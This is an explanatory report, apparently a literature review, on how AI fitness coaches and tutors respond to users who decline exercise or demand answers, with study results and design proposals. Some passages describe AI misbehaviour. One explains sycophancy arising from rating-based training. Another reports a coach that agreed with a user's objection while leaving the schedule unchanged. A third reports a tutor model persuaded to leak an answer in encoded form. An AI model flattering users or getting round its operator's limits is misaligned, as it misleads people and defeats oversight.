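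An INSEAD Knowledge article advises companies not to notify users about broken streaks, to count streaks by the week, and to let users repair a break. The language app Duolingo allows repairs by selling "streak freezes" for in-app currency. These ideas are sensible for a coach too, although a hospital shouldn't make a patient earn her day off. The article also suggests telling users that the company is partly responsible for the break. A coach can say this if the app really failed to log a session, but otherwise it would be lying to make the user feel better.

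### Shame, and how little is known about it

In *Living well?*, Sheen, Porter and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of harm from fitness apps in public posts on X. They collected 58,881 posts about the five most profitable apps and kept the 13,799 with a negative tone. Software grouped these posts by topic, and the researchers interpreted the groups.

*Fitness apps may leave users feeling ashamed, new study finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the negative posts in a study of fitness apps described shame, disappointment or loss of motivation. Users wrote that they felt ashamed when they logged food they considered unhealthy, were irritated by frequent notifications and fell short of targets. One said that reaching a target weight would have required eating minus 700 calories a day.

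The study can't show how common shame is among users. A quarter of the negative posts is less than 6% of all the posts, and both figures count posts rather than people. People who post about an app are a small and unusual part of its users, one angry person can post many times, and someone who is deeply ashamed may tell nobody. The study does show that some users feel ashamed and what triggers it. That is enough to justify asking what a message about a missed target is supposed to achieve before an app sends it.

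### When a better plan weakens the intention

Even polite help can put people off. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) asked 543 people in Britain to set a personal goal, such as running a marathon or getting a promotion, with one of five chatbots. They also asked participants to make an if-then plan, which links an action to a cue ("if it's seven o'clock, I put my running shoes on").

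The simplest chatbot worked much like a form, with two fixed messages. The others added scripted steps, examples written by a language model, or feedback that kept prompting the user until the goal had a date and a measurable result.

| Chatbot | Specific goal (0–4) | Quality of plan (0–4) | Commitment to goal (1–5) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed messages | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
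| Scripted steps | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Steps and AI examples | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Steps and AI feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All of these | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

The most elaborate chatbot produced much better goals and plans, but people who used it felt less committed and less inclined to act. The fall in commitment wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.127) and may be due to chance. The fall in intention to act was significant (p = 0.005), but that result was exploratory.

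Schimpf and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the questions reduced people's sense of choice or provoked reactance. That would fit Chi and colleagues' experiment, in which people acted less on goals a model had written for them. But here people chose their own goals, so the reason may be simpler. Someone who has to say exactly when she will train for a marathon finds out how much time it takes. If that is the reason, the chatbot's questions were useful, because she learned this before paying the entry fee.

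The study lasted one session of 10 to 15 minutes, with no follow-up on what participants did afterwards. Its results can't show whether a loss of enthusiasm was helpful or harmful. Still, a coach that answers "not today" by asking which day, what time and what might get in the way behaves much like the most demanding of these chatbots.

### AI fitness coaches in use

Reports on AI coaches that people can buy are mostly anecdotes, including nearly everything in the next few paragraphs about Google's Fitbit coach. They show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does.

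*I quit all my AI fitness plans, and I feel free* describes how Song, a reviewer at *The Verge*, trained for a five-kilometre race with three AI products, including Fitbit's health coach. She found the Fitbit coach very easy to persuade. When she said she was tired, it generally told her to be gentle with herself and take another rest day, and it never challenged her excuses. Her spouse instead reminds her that she always feels better after a run and suggests going out for 15 minutes.

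But the same coach didn't always adapt to what Song told it. It recommended treadmill runs because of the cold weather. When Song said that she had no treadmill and hated running on them, it acknowledged this and then scheduled another treadmill run.

She eventually dropped the plans and ran the race in 36 minutes, five minutes faster than a run she had done while following the coaches. This compares only two runs by one person, and people tend to run faster on race days. Her remark about effort is more useful here. She said that explaining herself to the coach sometimes felt like so much work that she preferred to avoid it, which is what researchers mean by burden.

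Other users complained that the coach pushed too hard. *'The coach suggested I ditch my dog'* (Blake, 2026) reported "unhinged" fitness advice from the Fitbit coach, and its headline quotes a user whose dog was apparently getting in the way of their fitness. In October 2026, Google released an update to address problems including the coach's memory and how it communicates. *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (Stinson, 2026) found some users still unhappy at the end of November. One complained of long blocks of obvious, outdated or useless text, while others considered the coach a minor annoyance.

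*Give and Take* (Loerakker, Stefanidi and colleagues, 2025) studied a competitor more systematically. For two weeks, 36 people wore a WHOOP fitness tracker and talked to WHOOP Coach, the chatbot in its app. Using journals, interviews and usage records, the study concluded that the coach was most helpful when people had collected enough data about themselves and asked specific questions. First impressions often determined whether someone kept using it.

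The study examined how people make sense of their data, so it doesn't show how much prompting is best. It does suggest that "not today" is hard for a coach to answer, because it gives almost no specifics. In the first week, the reply may determine whether the user ever writes to the coach again. Loerakker and colleagues also point out that fitness trackers are commonly designed on the assumption that users always want to improve. A rest day isn't a lapse for someone who is content to stay as fit as she is.

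### How one product can fail both ways

The way companies build AI coaches makes it quite likely that the same coach will sometimes give in too easily and at other times push too hard. The explanation that follows is general, and the complaints about Fitbit don't establish what went wrong in its system.

Developers commonly train chat models partly on people's ratings. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the message "I'm tired today": one tells the user to rest and be kind to herself, and the other suggests a ten-minute walk to see how she feels. The first is more pleasant to read, so raters will often choose it. They never find out whether the user was ill, or whether she rested for two weeks and missed her race. Training on many such choices makes the model more likely to go along with whatever the user seems to want, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

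The operator then adds a fixed goal to the model's instructions, such as "help the user become fitter", and the model weighs every message in every conversation against it. If the operator doesn't mention dogs, family or a bad week at work, the model can only treat them as obstacles. When a user walks slowly because her dog keeps stopping, leaving the dog at home is a logical answer. The operator may also not specify when the coach should stop. General models do argue when they have a goal to defend, as GPT-5.5 often did in the simulated health coaching described earlier.

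Song's treadmill shows how the two can combine. A model trained to earn high ratings replies graciously in the chat. But the schedule may come from a different part of the system, which uses the goal and the weather forecast and never receives her objection. The coach agrees with her but her schedule stays the same, which is arguably worse than an honest refusal.

Making the coach firmer in general would reduce the first problem but worsen the second, and making it more agreeable would do the reverse. So an operator has to write down when the coach may press the user, how many times, and what it must change in the schedule once the user answers.

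### After "not today"

Neither HeartSteps nor Drink Less tested a prompt sent to someone who had just refused, and such a prompt would probably do no better than the ones they tested. If a walking suggestion adds half a minute of walking for people who haven't said no, a second suggestion is unlikely to add more for someone who has. A user who has just refused hasn't forgotten her exercises, so a reminder doesn't help, and pressure is most likely to provoke reactance right after she has made a choice.

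A coach should therefore accept "not today" without asking for a reason or a new plan, and send nothing more about exercise that day, including messages already scheduled. For the knee patient, it should first ask briefly about pain and warning signs. If a user has said in advance that she likes a nudge, the coach can offer a ten-minute version of the exercise once, as Song's spouse does.

The day after a user says "not today", the app can send its usual reminder without mentioning the missed session. The Drink Less trial gives little reason to think that one evening without a reminder will lose a user. A month without reminders may be riskier. Users who got none stopped after a median of seven days, compared with eleven for those who got them, though the trial was too small to show whether this difference was due to chance. So a single "not today" shouldn't switch the reminders off for good.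 If the app counts anything, it should count sessions per week, so that a day off doesn't break a streak.

When a user says "not today" three or four times in a row, the coach should ask whether she wants the reminders at another time, less often, or not at all, instead of asking about the exercise. *Conceptualising an Initial Design Space* lists fading and "designed absence" among the ways a system can be present, and a coach that offers these gives her options between daily prompts and deleting the app.

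Operators could test all this with their own micro-randomised trial. Each time a user says "not today", the app would randomly choose between accepting it in a few words, asking whether tomorrow would suit them, and offering a shorter session. Operators would then compare how much users exercised in the week after each response and how many turned off their reminders. They shouldn't count how often users opened the app, since some will open it to turn off reminders.

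## How long a tutor should withhold the answer

A pupil who tells an algebra tutor "just give me the answer" usually wants to get past the current equation, not stop for the day. If the tutor gives her the answer at once, she may be no better at solving the next equation, but if it withholds the answer too long, she may close the window or ask another chatbot. Researchers who build tutoring software call this the assistance dilemma, and in 2008 Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues described it as a fundamental unsolved problem.

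### Practice with the answers on tap

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known evidence against giving answers freely, from an experiment in late 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a maths topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

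The researchers randomised what pupils could use during practice. Some classes had only their textbook and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A third group had a tutor that ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints, not answers. The scores come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In the table, each AI group's score is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI.

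| What pupils had during practice | Practice score | Exam score, with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot as well | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving tutor as well | 65% | 32% |

Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. The message they sent it most often was "What is the answer?" They didn't realise they had learned less. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor believed it had raised their exam scores, but it hadn't. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that even high achievers were too optimistic. So when a pupil says seeing the answer has taught her how to do a problem, the tutor should check by giving her another problem.

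Hints prevented the harm, but pupils who got them didn't learn more than pupils who used a textbook. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, because the hint-giving tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, while the plain chatbot got only about half of the practice problems right. Bastani and colleagues examined this difference and concluded that pupils' reliance on the chatbot did more damage than its errors. Staff also kept pupils off other websites during the sessions, which nobody can do for homework.

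Getting answers doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students with AI did better on a test they took afterwards without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. The two groups may have differed from the start, but the result suggests that a tutor should consider what the student does with an answer as well as whether she gets one.

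### Struggle that leads somewhere

Tutors withhold answers on the theory that struggling with a problem teaches something. The learning scientist Manu Kapur's work on "productive failure" supports this on one condition. According to the research summary in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026), attempting a problem before being taught the method helps only if later teaching draws the attempts together, for example by comparing them with contrasting cases. Similarly, confusion can help people learn if they resolve it, but otherwise they tend to get frustrated and then give up.

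Suppose a pupil expands 3(*x* + 4) as 3*x* + 4. Asking her "Are you sure?" for half an hour will teach her very little. But if the tutor then has her put *x* = 3 into both expressions, she gets 21 from one and 13 from the other, which gives her a reason to listen to an explanation of the bracket. The tutor then needs to give that explanation, or the exercise will only have made her fail.

A tutor that withholds the answer can also lose students. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a question-asking tutor that a university instructor built for a class of about 15. The instructor found it excellent for students who were willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because they could open an unrestricted chatbot in another browser tab.

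*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) summarises a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 American middle schools. The median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and most messages were one or two words or a click on a suggested prompt. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what Khan Academy practice achieves without generative AI. Khanmigo's withholding of answers may not be the main reason for these results, since it also waited for students to ask for help. Nearly all students tried it, but the median student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes.

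Even students who stay may resent being questioned. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and Narne (2026) randomly assigned 132 programming students to one of four AI assistants, which differed in teaching style and in how much information they had about the student's task. Students gave the lowest ratings to the assistant that taught by asking questions and had access to both the full problem and the student's solution. Perhaps students find questions more annoying when the assistant could clearly give the answer.

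### Older stopping rules

Tutoring software had to limit unproductive struggle long before language models existed. It used one limit for how long a student could struggle with a single problem, and another for how many problems she could attempt before the software classified the practice as ineffective.

Each time a student asks for help on a problem, the software gives the next, more specific hint in a fixed sequence. The last one, the "bottom-out hint", contains the answer. Reviews cited by Hou and colleagues advise keeping this hint available so that a stuck student has a way out. But some students click through the hints until the answer appears and then copy it, which Ryan Baker and colleagues called "gaming the system" in 2004. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) cites their work as evidence that students who do this learn substantially less.

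In 2013, Joseph Beck and Yue Gong introduced the term "wheel-spinning" for when a student practises a skill on problem after problem without getting closer to mastering it. In their working definition, mastery means three correct answers in a row, and a student is wheel-spinning if she hasn't managed that within ten problems.

Suppose a school assigns Aisha, a 13-year-old, an algebra tutor that applies both limits. Her first equation is 3(*x* + 4) = 21, and she writes 3*x* + 4 = 21. The first hint points to the bracket, the second explains that the 3 multiplies everything inside it, and the third gives the answer, 3*x* + 12 = 21, so *x* = 3. She copies it, and the tutor counts the problem as incorrect because she needed the last hint. Of the first ten problems, she gets only the third, fourth, seventh and ninth right on her own. Her longest run of correct answers is two, so after the tenth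 problem the tutor classes her as wheel-spinning and stops setting these equations.

An eleventh equation of the same kind probably won't help her, so the software should do something different, such as going back to multiplying out brackets, showing her a complete worked example or telling her teacher.

Ten is an arbitrary number, and Aisha may have been close. Later "when to stop" policies replace the fixed number with a forecast. Joseph Rollinson and Emma Brunskill proposed one in 2015 that stops practice when another answer would barely change the software's prediction of how the student will do. If Aisha has a 40% chance of solving the next equation, and would still have about a 40% chance on the one after it whether she got it right or wrong, there is little point in setting it. The same policy stops practice for a student whose forecast has settled at 95%, because she has little left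 to learn.

These rules use only students' right and wrong answers and the hints they request. Aisha can't tell the software that she understands brackets but keeps losing track of minus signs. She could tell a tutor built on a language model, but she could also tell it to "just write it", and the tutor would then have to decide how much weight to give that request.

### CoMeT: giving way one decision at a time

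Hou and colleagues built CoMeT, a programming tutor that treats "just write it" as a request for help with one decision. It separates how much of the work the tutor does from how much the learner decides. CoMeT may write the entire program, but it first asks the learner to make the decisions the program depends on.

One of its tasks is to write a bus-fare calculator in Python. Adults pay $1.40, plus $0.30 at peak times, which the instructions define as before 9 a.m. or from 5 p.m. onwards. By design, the instructions leave four matters for the learner to settle or notice, including whether a fare at exactly 9:00 is peak.

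The tutor keeps track of two things. *U* is the set of decisions that the learner hasn't settled, and *r* is the current level of help, which starts at 1. If *c* is the set of decisions that the learner's latest message or work settles, then after each turn *t*:

*U*ₜ₊₁ = *U*ₜ − *c*ₜ

In other words, the tutor crosses settled decisions off the list. The level of help changes separately:

- *r*ₜ₊₁ = 1 if the learner used the last piece of help
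- *r*ₜ₊₁ = *r*ₜ + 1 if the tutor gave help and the learner didn't use it
- *r*ₜ₊₁ = *r*ₜ otherwise, for instance when the learner asks a simple factual question and the tutor just answers it

At level 1, the tutor names the decision and points to where the learner can find the answer. At level 2, it asks again with a specific hint. At level 3, it works through a similar decision in a smaller problem and asks the learner to apply the idea. Above level 3, it makes the decision for the learner, explains the choice in a clause and builds with it.

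Suppose Dan opens the bus-fare task and types "just write it". All four decisions are open and *r* is 1, so the tutor says it needs to know what happens at 9:00 and points him to the words "before 9am". He types "just write it" again, and *r* rises to 2. The tutor asks whether 9:00 is itself before 9. He repeats his request, and *r* rises to 3. The tutor describes a shop that delivers free on orders above $50 but charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50, and asks what that means for his bus. Dan types "just write it" a fourth time. The tutor tells him it will treat 9:00 as off-peak, because "before 9" excludes it, and writes that into his work.

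Three decisions remain. The tutor returns to level 1 for the next one, whether the travel card discount comes before or after the peak surcharge. Dan answers "card last", which leaves two decisions, and *r* stays at 1. If he had asked for help twice and then typed "just write it", that would have counted as his third round, so changing how he asked wouldn't have returned him to the lightest help.

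Anyone copying this design should check the pseudocode and the model's instructions against the paper's description. Hou and colleagues write that the tutor returns to level 1 after conceding a decision, but their pseudocode omits that step. A tutor built from the pseudocode would give Dan the next decision as soon as he said "just write it" again. Some of the instructions also tell the model to concede after two requests instead of three.

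The hardest part in practice is judging whether a learner has used the help. CoMeT first looks for set patterns in the learner's messages and work. If those are inconclusive, a language model gives a one-word verdict, and if that is unclear, a long enough message counts as use. The results suggest that length is a poor test, and that a short reply to the question is a better sign than a long one about something else. After learners wrote about a different decision, the tutor later had to concede 65% of the decisions still open, though there were only 20 of these. After a bare "it's fine" about the right decision, the tutor had to concede 20% of 49.

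### What 131 learners did with it

Hou and colleagues tested CoMeT with 131 adults who completed three short Python tasks about bus fares, a pizza order and a library's night staffing. Each person used a different tutor for each task, in one of six orders. One tutor answered questions and wrote code whenever asked, another only asked questions, and the third was CoMeT. All three ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

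The question-only tutor did give learners the answer if they said they were giving up or made no progress for a set number of rounds. CoMeT had the same rule in addition to its levels of help.

| | Answers on request | CoMeT | Only asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration (1–5) | 2.02 | 2.44 | 2.73 |
| Effort (1–5) | 2.98 | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Learner asked the tutor to do the work | 51.1% of sessions | 50.4% | 23.7% |
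| Tutor put its own plan or code into the learner's work | 23.7% of sessions | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| Complete programs the tutor wrote in the chat, per session | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Signs of distress | 0.8% of sessions | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Full surrender of the answer | 59.5% of sessions | 6.1% | 16.0% |

CoMeT frustrated learners less than the question-only tutor and more than the one that simply answered. But when the researchers asked everyone at the end which tutor was the most frustrating, 40 people named CoMeT and 40 named the question-only tutor, so CoMeT's advantage over the question-only tutor seems real but modest.

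CoMeT fully surrendered the answer in one session in sixteen, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor. For these two tutors, "full surrender" counts only sessions in which the emergency exit opened. It excludes cases where CoMeT conceded a decision after three refusals and wrote the code for it. CoMeT wrote complete programs in the chat about as often as the tutor that answered on request. Its learners had usually had to face the decisions first, as the design intended, but the low surrender rate is not a sign of success for an instructor who wants students to write the code themselves.

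The records also provide some evidence about how many times to ask. Learners resolved the difficulty after 37.0% of first requests, 27.5% of second ones and 21.8% of third ones. If those rates apply to one difficulty in succession, about 64% would be resolved within three requests. The second and third requests still help, but each helps less than the one before. Three is a reasonable limit, but it may not be the best one, because nobody tested CoMeT with a limit of two or five.

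The study didn't test learning afterwards, so it can't show whether giving way after three requests teaches people more than giving way after one. It also left out those who quit. Of the 162 people who began, 21 completed no task and nine completed only one or two. Hou and colleagues don't report which tutor those 30 people were using when they stopped.

### Holding firm, or giving way after six replies

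Pisan built a tutor for two university data structures courses. Pleading with it does not bring a student closer to the answer, whereas in CoMeT each refusal does.

The tutor has eight levels of help, ranging from encouragement to a complete solution. Before each reply, ordinary code sets the highest level the tutor may use, based on the student's record of mastery, not the wording of the message. Students who know less get more help. Another program removes solution code from the reply, and a second language model checks risky replies before the student sees them. Only an instructor can unlock complete solutions.

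The tutor has extra safeguards because a language model tends to reveal the answer when users push for it. In the tutor's logs, one user talked the model into giving the answer in an encoded form. During testing, the model also followed the rule against giving code but told the student exactly which symbol was wrong, which is enough to solve most debugging exercises.

Pisan counts blocking honest requests as a failure, because frustrated students go back to unrestricted chatbots. In the first run, the checker sent back 43% of the tutor's replies to honest requests. One reason was that a confident student who pasted in broken code got too little help to find the fault. Pisan raised the minimum help for such students to a description of the approach in words. By the final run, the checker sent back no replies to honest requests, and the tutor stayed within its limits every time it was put under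 pressure. But each run had only about two dozen messages, all from scripted characters who can't get fed up and leave, so these tests can't show whether real students would put up with the tutor.

Asher and colleagues set a limit on the conversation instead. When a learner gets a problem wrong, their tutor asks guiding questions, then states the correct equation if the learner hasn't found it after six replies. They tested it with 400 American adults who couldn't yet turn a word problem about fencing into an equation. After each of three practice problems, participants received only the correct answer, a general explanation, a general explanation plus an explanation of their own mistake, or questions from the tutor.

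The tutor guided its 99 learners to the right answer after 131 of their 206 mistakes, or 64%. On harder versions of the practice problems, these learners scored 54%, compared with an average of 45% for the two groups who got explanations. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit, and the difference of 0.24 standard deviations only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). The tutor's learners did no better than the others on questions that went beyond what they had practised.

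Asher and colleagues had also expected learners to find the questioning more burdensome, but the questioned learners reported less frustration than the explanation groups (2.5 versus about 3.1 on a six-point scale). In Hou and colleagues' CoMeT study, questions made people more frustrated. The results most likely differ because the questioning was compared with different alternatives. Learners in the CoMeT study could compare it with a tutor that did the work for them, while Asher and colleagues' explanation groups read about their mistakes and moved on without a chance to fix them. People may not mind questions that get them to the answer.

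Learners with the tutor spent 13.3 minutes on practice, compared with about seven for the others. They might have learned as much by spending the extra six minutes on more problems. The experiment didn't vary the six-reply limit, so it can't show whether a limit of four would have been better.

| Tutor | What a student gets by pleading | When the student sees the answer | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
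| CoMeT | More help each time | After three requests, for one decision only | 131 adults |
| Pisan's | Nothing extra | Only if the instructor allows it | Scripted characters |
| Asher and colleagues' | Another guiding question | After six replies on a problem | 99 adults |

Of the three designs, Asher and colleagues' has the best evidence of learning. A limit like theirs is safer than Pisan's design for students working alone, because nobody else will notice that they are stuck. A firmer tutor is easier to defend when an instructor reads the records and can unlock a solution.

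### What the 885 students actually did

Hou and colleagues say that students go elsewhere when a tutor only asks questions and never helps. The first evidence they cite is a study in which half of 885 students switched off the guardrails, but that study supports a weaker claim.

*Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes one weekly lab of a large programming course. Students had three short tasks and an AI assistant that explained ideas but wouldn't write code. A "See Solution" button removed the restriction. Of the 885 students, 440 pressed it at least once, and 122 (14%) pressed it for all three tasks.

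The assistant asked questions, but it also explained concepts and the rules of the programming language. The students stayed in the same program and pressed a button that staff had told them they were welcome to use. The lab tasks were worth 0.1% of the course grade, so students had little reason not to press the button.

The set-up also made the restricted assistant look worse than necessary. The assistant couldn't see the problem, so students had to describe it. The instructions for the first task were to ask the assistant to write the code, which it then refused to do. Not surprisingly, 39% of students pressed the button for that task.

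Students most often pressed the button because they were stuck or wanted to check their work, and some worked backwards from the solution to see how it was done. Others had a deadline, were curious or admitted to being lazy. Students who pressed the button for all three tasks averaged 66 on supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never pressed it. The button probably didn't cause much of that gap, since this was one small lab and weaker students needed it more.

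Some students who left the restriction on felt that seeing a solution would spoil the learning, and a few thought it was cheating even though staff allowed it. One student asked the staff not to "give us the option to be lazy". A tutor could offer such students a setting that delays the answer, as long as they can change it later.

The study shows that many students will take an answer when it is easy and permitted, but it doesn't show that withholding drives half of them away. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that a tutor might offer the solution once a student has been stuck for a long time. Asher and colleagues' tutor and CoMeT both do something close to this.

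### Pretending to give up

If a tutor gives the answer to students who say they are giving up, some will say so when they aren't. This is another form of gaming the system, and it is easier than rapid clicking because typing "I can't do this" takes no skill.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their records whether learners gave up sincerely or strategically. They argue that learners gave up less often with CoMeT either way, because answering its question is an easier way to get help.

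That argument is only partly convincing. The incentive makes sense for someone who can answer the question. The bus-fare task has four open decisions, so Dan could settle them with four short replies, or refuse up to twelve requests and wait for the tutor to concede each one. But a learner who keeps repeating "just write it" doesn't need to pretend to be defeated, because CoMeT will give way anyway. The low rate of declared surrender may therefore reflect a different form of gaming rather than less of it.

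Pisan's approach is to have the tutor disregard what students say. When one of the scripted characters claims that a teaching assistant has said it is fine to have the solution, the tutor ignores the claim. It would also have to ignore a student who truthfully says she has been stuck for two hours and is in tears.

If a tutor doubts a struggling student who is really stuck, she may conclude that she can't do maths, which is worse than losing one exercise to a student who is pretending. In the earlier model of when to press a user, the threshold for believing "I give up" is therefore low for most homework. To make pretending less useful, the tutor can give the answer to one step with a short explanation, and soon afterwards set a similar problem without help. Aisha can do the new problem if she understood the explanation, but if she only copied the answer, she will get stuck again and will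 have saved very little time.

If a student keeps asking for every answer, the tutor should tell the teacher what it has seen, without accusing the student of cheating. She may be lazy, but she may also have missed the lesson on brackets.

### Wanting the answer and wanting to stop

A student who asks for the answer often wants to carry on. Many students who pressed "See Solution" were trying to understand a problem or get to the next one. Giving the answer can also protect the student's larger goal. Asher and colleagues cite research showing that students often abandon online assignments after making mistakes. In their own study, people who resolved more of their mistakes were more interested in the topic afterwards. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that unresolved failure puts people off a subject.

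CoMeT's emergency exit treats "I give up" as a request for the answer. That is usually right, but if Dan means he is giving up Python, telling him whether 9:00 is peak doesn't help. When the message is unclear, the tutor can ask once: "Do you want the answer to this one, or to stop?"

If Dan wants to stop, the tutor shouldn't respond with its levels of help. It's reasonable for the tutor to wait for three requests in a row before it reveals one decision in a program, but requiring three before it lets somebody close the program would be an obstacle. ChatGPT's study mode restricts how the model helps, but it doesn't keep a pupil in the conversation, even when a school has locked it on. Dan is an adult learning for his own reasons, so the tutor can save his work and let him go. Aisha's worksheet is still due on Friday, but she can stop for tonight, and the tutor can tell her teacher that she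 was stuck on brackets.

A student can also give up learning without saying so. If she asks for every answer and copies it, she may use the tutor every day for a year, and the company will count her as a loyal user. Only a problem she has to solve without help will reveal that she stopped learning algebra months ago. When that happens, the tutor should raise it with her plainly and ask what she wants from the sessions. If she wants to pass an exam, the copying isn't helping her. If she only wants to get the homework done, withholding more answers won't change her mind about algebra, and her teacher is in a better position to try.

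## Pain, fatigue and refusal in rehabilitation and exercise

An exercise coach that pushes someone to continue for too long can injure them, while a tutor that does so wastes a student's evening. The coach also can't feel what the user feels. When a knee patient says "stop" halfway through a bend, she may be reporting something that nobody else could know yet. The coach should stop the movement before asking questions, even though the pain may turn out to be harmless and she may be glad to carry on.

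Yet few people would finish rehabilitation if they stopped every time they felt pain. In *Exercise‐induced pain within endurance exercise settings*, O'Malley, Smith and colleagues (2024) distinguish the brief muscle pain of hard exercise from later soreness, injury and chronic pain. They complain that researchers often confuse these. A user who says "it hurts" could mean any of the four.

### Symptoms that end a session

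Clinicians stop an exercise session at once for chest pain or pressure, faintness, unusual breathlessness, new confusion, or sudden weakness on one side of the body. They also worry about a pop in a limb followed by sharp pain, a joint that locks or gives way, and a leg that suddenly can't bear weight. Chest pain that doesn't ease with rest, severe breathlessness, and signs of a stroke are reasons to call an ambulance.

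These rules apply whatever the patient wants. If she types that her chest feels tight but she would like to finish the set, the coach should end the set and tell her to get help. The rules also come before any counselling technique. If she reports a swollen calf, the coach should not respond by reflecting on how discouraged she sounds.

### Pain scores and the next morning

For lesser pain, many physiotherapists use a pain-monitoring model, in which the patient rates her pain from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable). *Efficacy of heel lifts for mid-portion Achilles tendinopathy (the LIFT trial)* describes a typical version for people with a painful Achilles tendon. They may keep up their usual activities if the pain stays at 5 or below and settles by the following morning. Above 5, they have to do less. *Efficacy of different load intensity and time-under-tension calf loading protocols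 for Achilles* has patients whose pain passes 5 on a test hop or heel raise cut their most intense activity by 20–50% and repeat the test each week.

Suppose a runner with a sore Achilles tendon runs for 40 minutes on Monday. Her pain reaches 4 but settles by Tuesday morning, so she can repeat the run. On Thursday it reaches 4 again, and on Friday she is limping. Her next run should be easier because of the limp, even though Thursday's score was acceptable. If her pain reaches 6 during Sunday's run, she should ease off immediately, and cutting the following run by 20–50% would make it 20 to 32 minutes long. A coach that asks about pain only during exercise would miss Friday's limp.

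The evidence suggests that allowing some pain during exercise is at least as good as forbidding it. *Should exercises be painful in the management of chronic musculoskeletal pain?* (Smith, Hendrick and colleagues, 2017) combined seven trials with 385 people who had been in pain for more than three months. In the first three months, those whose exercises could hurt had slightly less pain (0.27 standard deviations) than those who did pain-free exercises. After that there was no clear difference, and function and disability didn't differ at any point. In one of the trials, of people waiting for shoulder surgery, 24% of the group with painful exercises later chose the operation, compared with 63% of the pain-free group. But the two groups did different exercises, so allowing pain may not explain the difference.

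Runners and jumpers with Achilles pain may not need to give up their sport either. *Autoregulation in Resistance Training for Lower Limb Tendinopathy* describes a trial in which patients who kept sprinting and jumping under a pain-monitoring rule reported similar pain and function to those who stopped.

The limit of 5 is largely a convention. *Painful considerations in exercise-management for rotator cuff related shoulder pain*, a review of shoulder exercise studies, found that only 36% of them justified their pain rules, usually by saying that the best rule is unknown. Studies that discouraged pain had even less support for their rules, and only one cited a source, an expert consensus statement.

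A coach also shouldn't use a pain limit designed for one condition on another. A new knee is normally very painful, so a limit designed for sore tendons might rule out every exercise in the second week after surgery. The physiotherapist should set the knee patient's limit, and the coach should apply it.

*Exercise-Induced Hypoalgesia*, a review of how exercise reduces pain, suggests that people who are exhausted, easily hurt or afraid of moving may do better with gentle exercise that builds up gradually. Singh, Miatke and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of exercise on clinical pain*, similarly conclude that exercise is safe and effective for people with ongoing pain, and that they can benefit from starting low and building up slowly. When such a patient says "I can't", an easier exercise may suit her better than encouragement to finish the hard one.

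### What a device can detect

A phone, camera or wristband can measure movement fairly well, but most of the signs that matter here are things a patient feels.

| Possible problem | What a device may pick up | What the coach has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Slower or smaller movements | A score now and another tomorrow morning |
| Heart trouble | Heart rate and, on some watches, an irregular rhythm | Chest tightness, dizziness, breathlessness |
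| Infection or blood clot | Redness in a photo, or a thermometer reading | Fever, calf pain, swelling on one side |
| Fatigue | Fewer repetitions, falling speed | Whether this is ordinary tiredness or something new |

Even the readings a device does get can mislead. Beta-blockers, a common heart medicine, keep the heart rate low, so a patient who takes them can be struggling while her wristband shows a reassuring heart rate. If she stops moving, the phone can't distinguish fainting from going to answer the door.

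Reading effort from a person's face is also harder in a gym than in a demonstration. Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot*, built a robot running coach that was supposed to judge effort partly from the runner's face. As people ran faster and for longer, the face tracking began to fail, probably because the treadmill shook the camera. The researchers stopped using it. Instead, the robot gauged effort by asking runners how they felt, and they tapped "good", "ok" or "not great" on a tablet.

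### Holding on beside a software partner

Machines can keep people exercising for longer without verbal encouragement. In *Cyber Buddy is Better than No Buddy*, Feltz, Forlenza and colleagues (2014) asked 120 students to hold each of five plank exercises for as long as they could, and then repeat them. In the second round, a quarter of the students worked alone. The rest had an on-screen partner, which was either a recording presented as a live student, a cartoon-like version of that recording that the researchers described as computer-generated, or a plainly artificial animated character.

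The experiment relied on the Köhler effect, in which the weaker member of a team tries harder because the result depends on her. The researchers told students that their partner was 40% better than them, and that the team's score would be how long the first person to give up had lasted. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations and are calculated from the study's test statistics.

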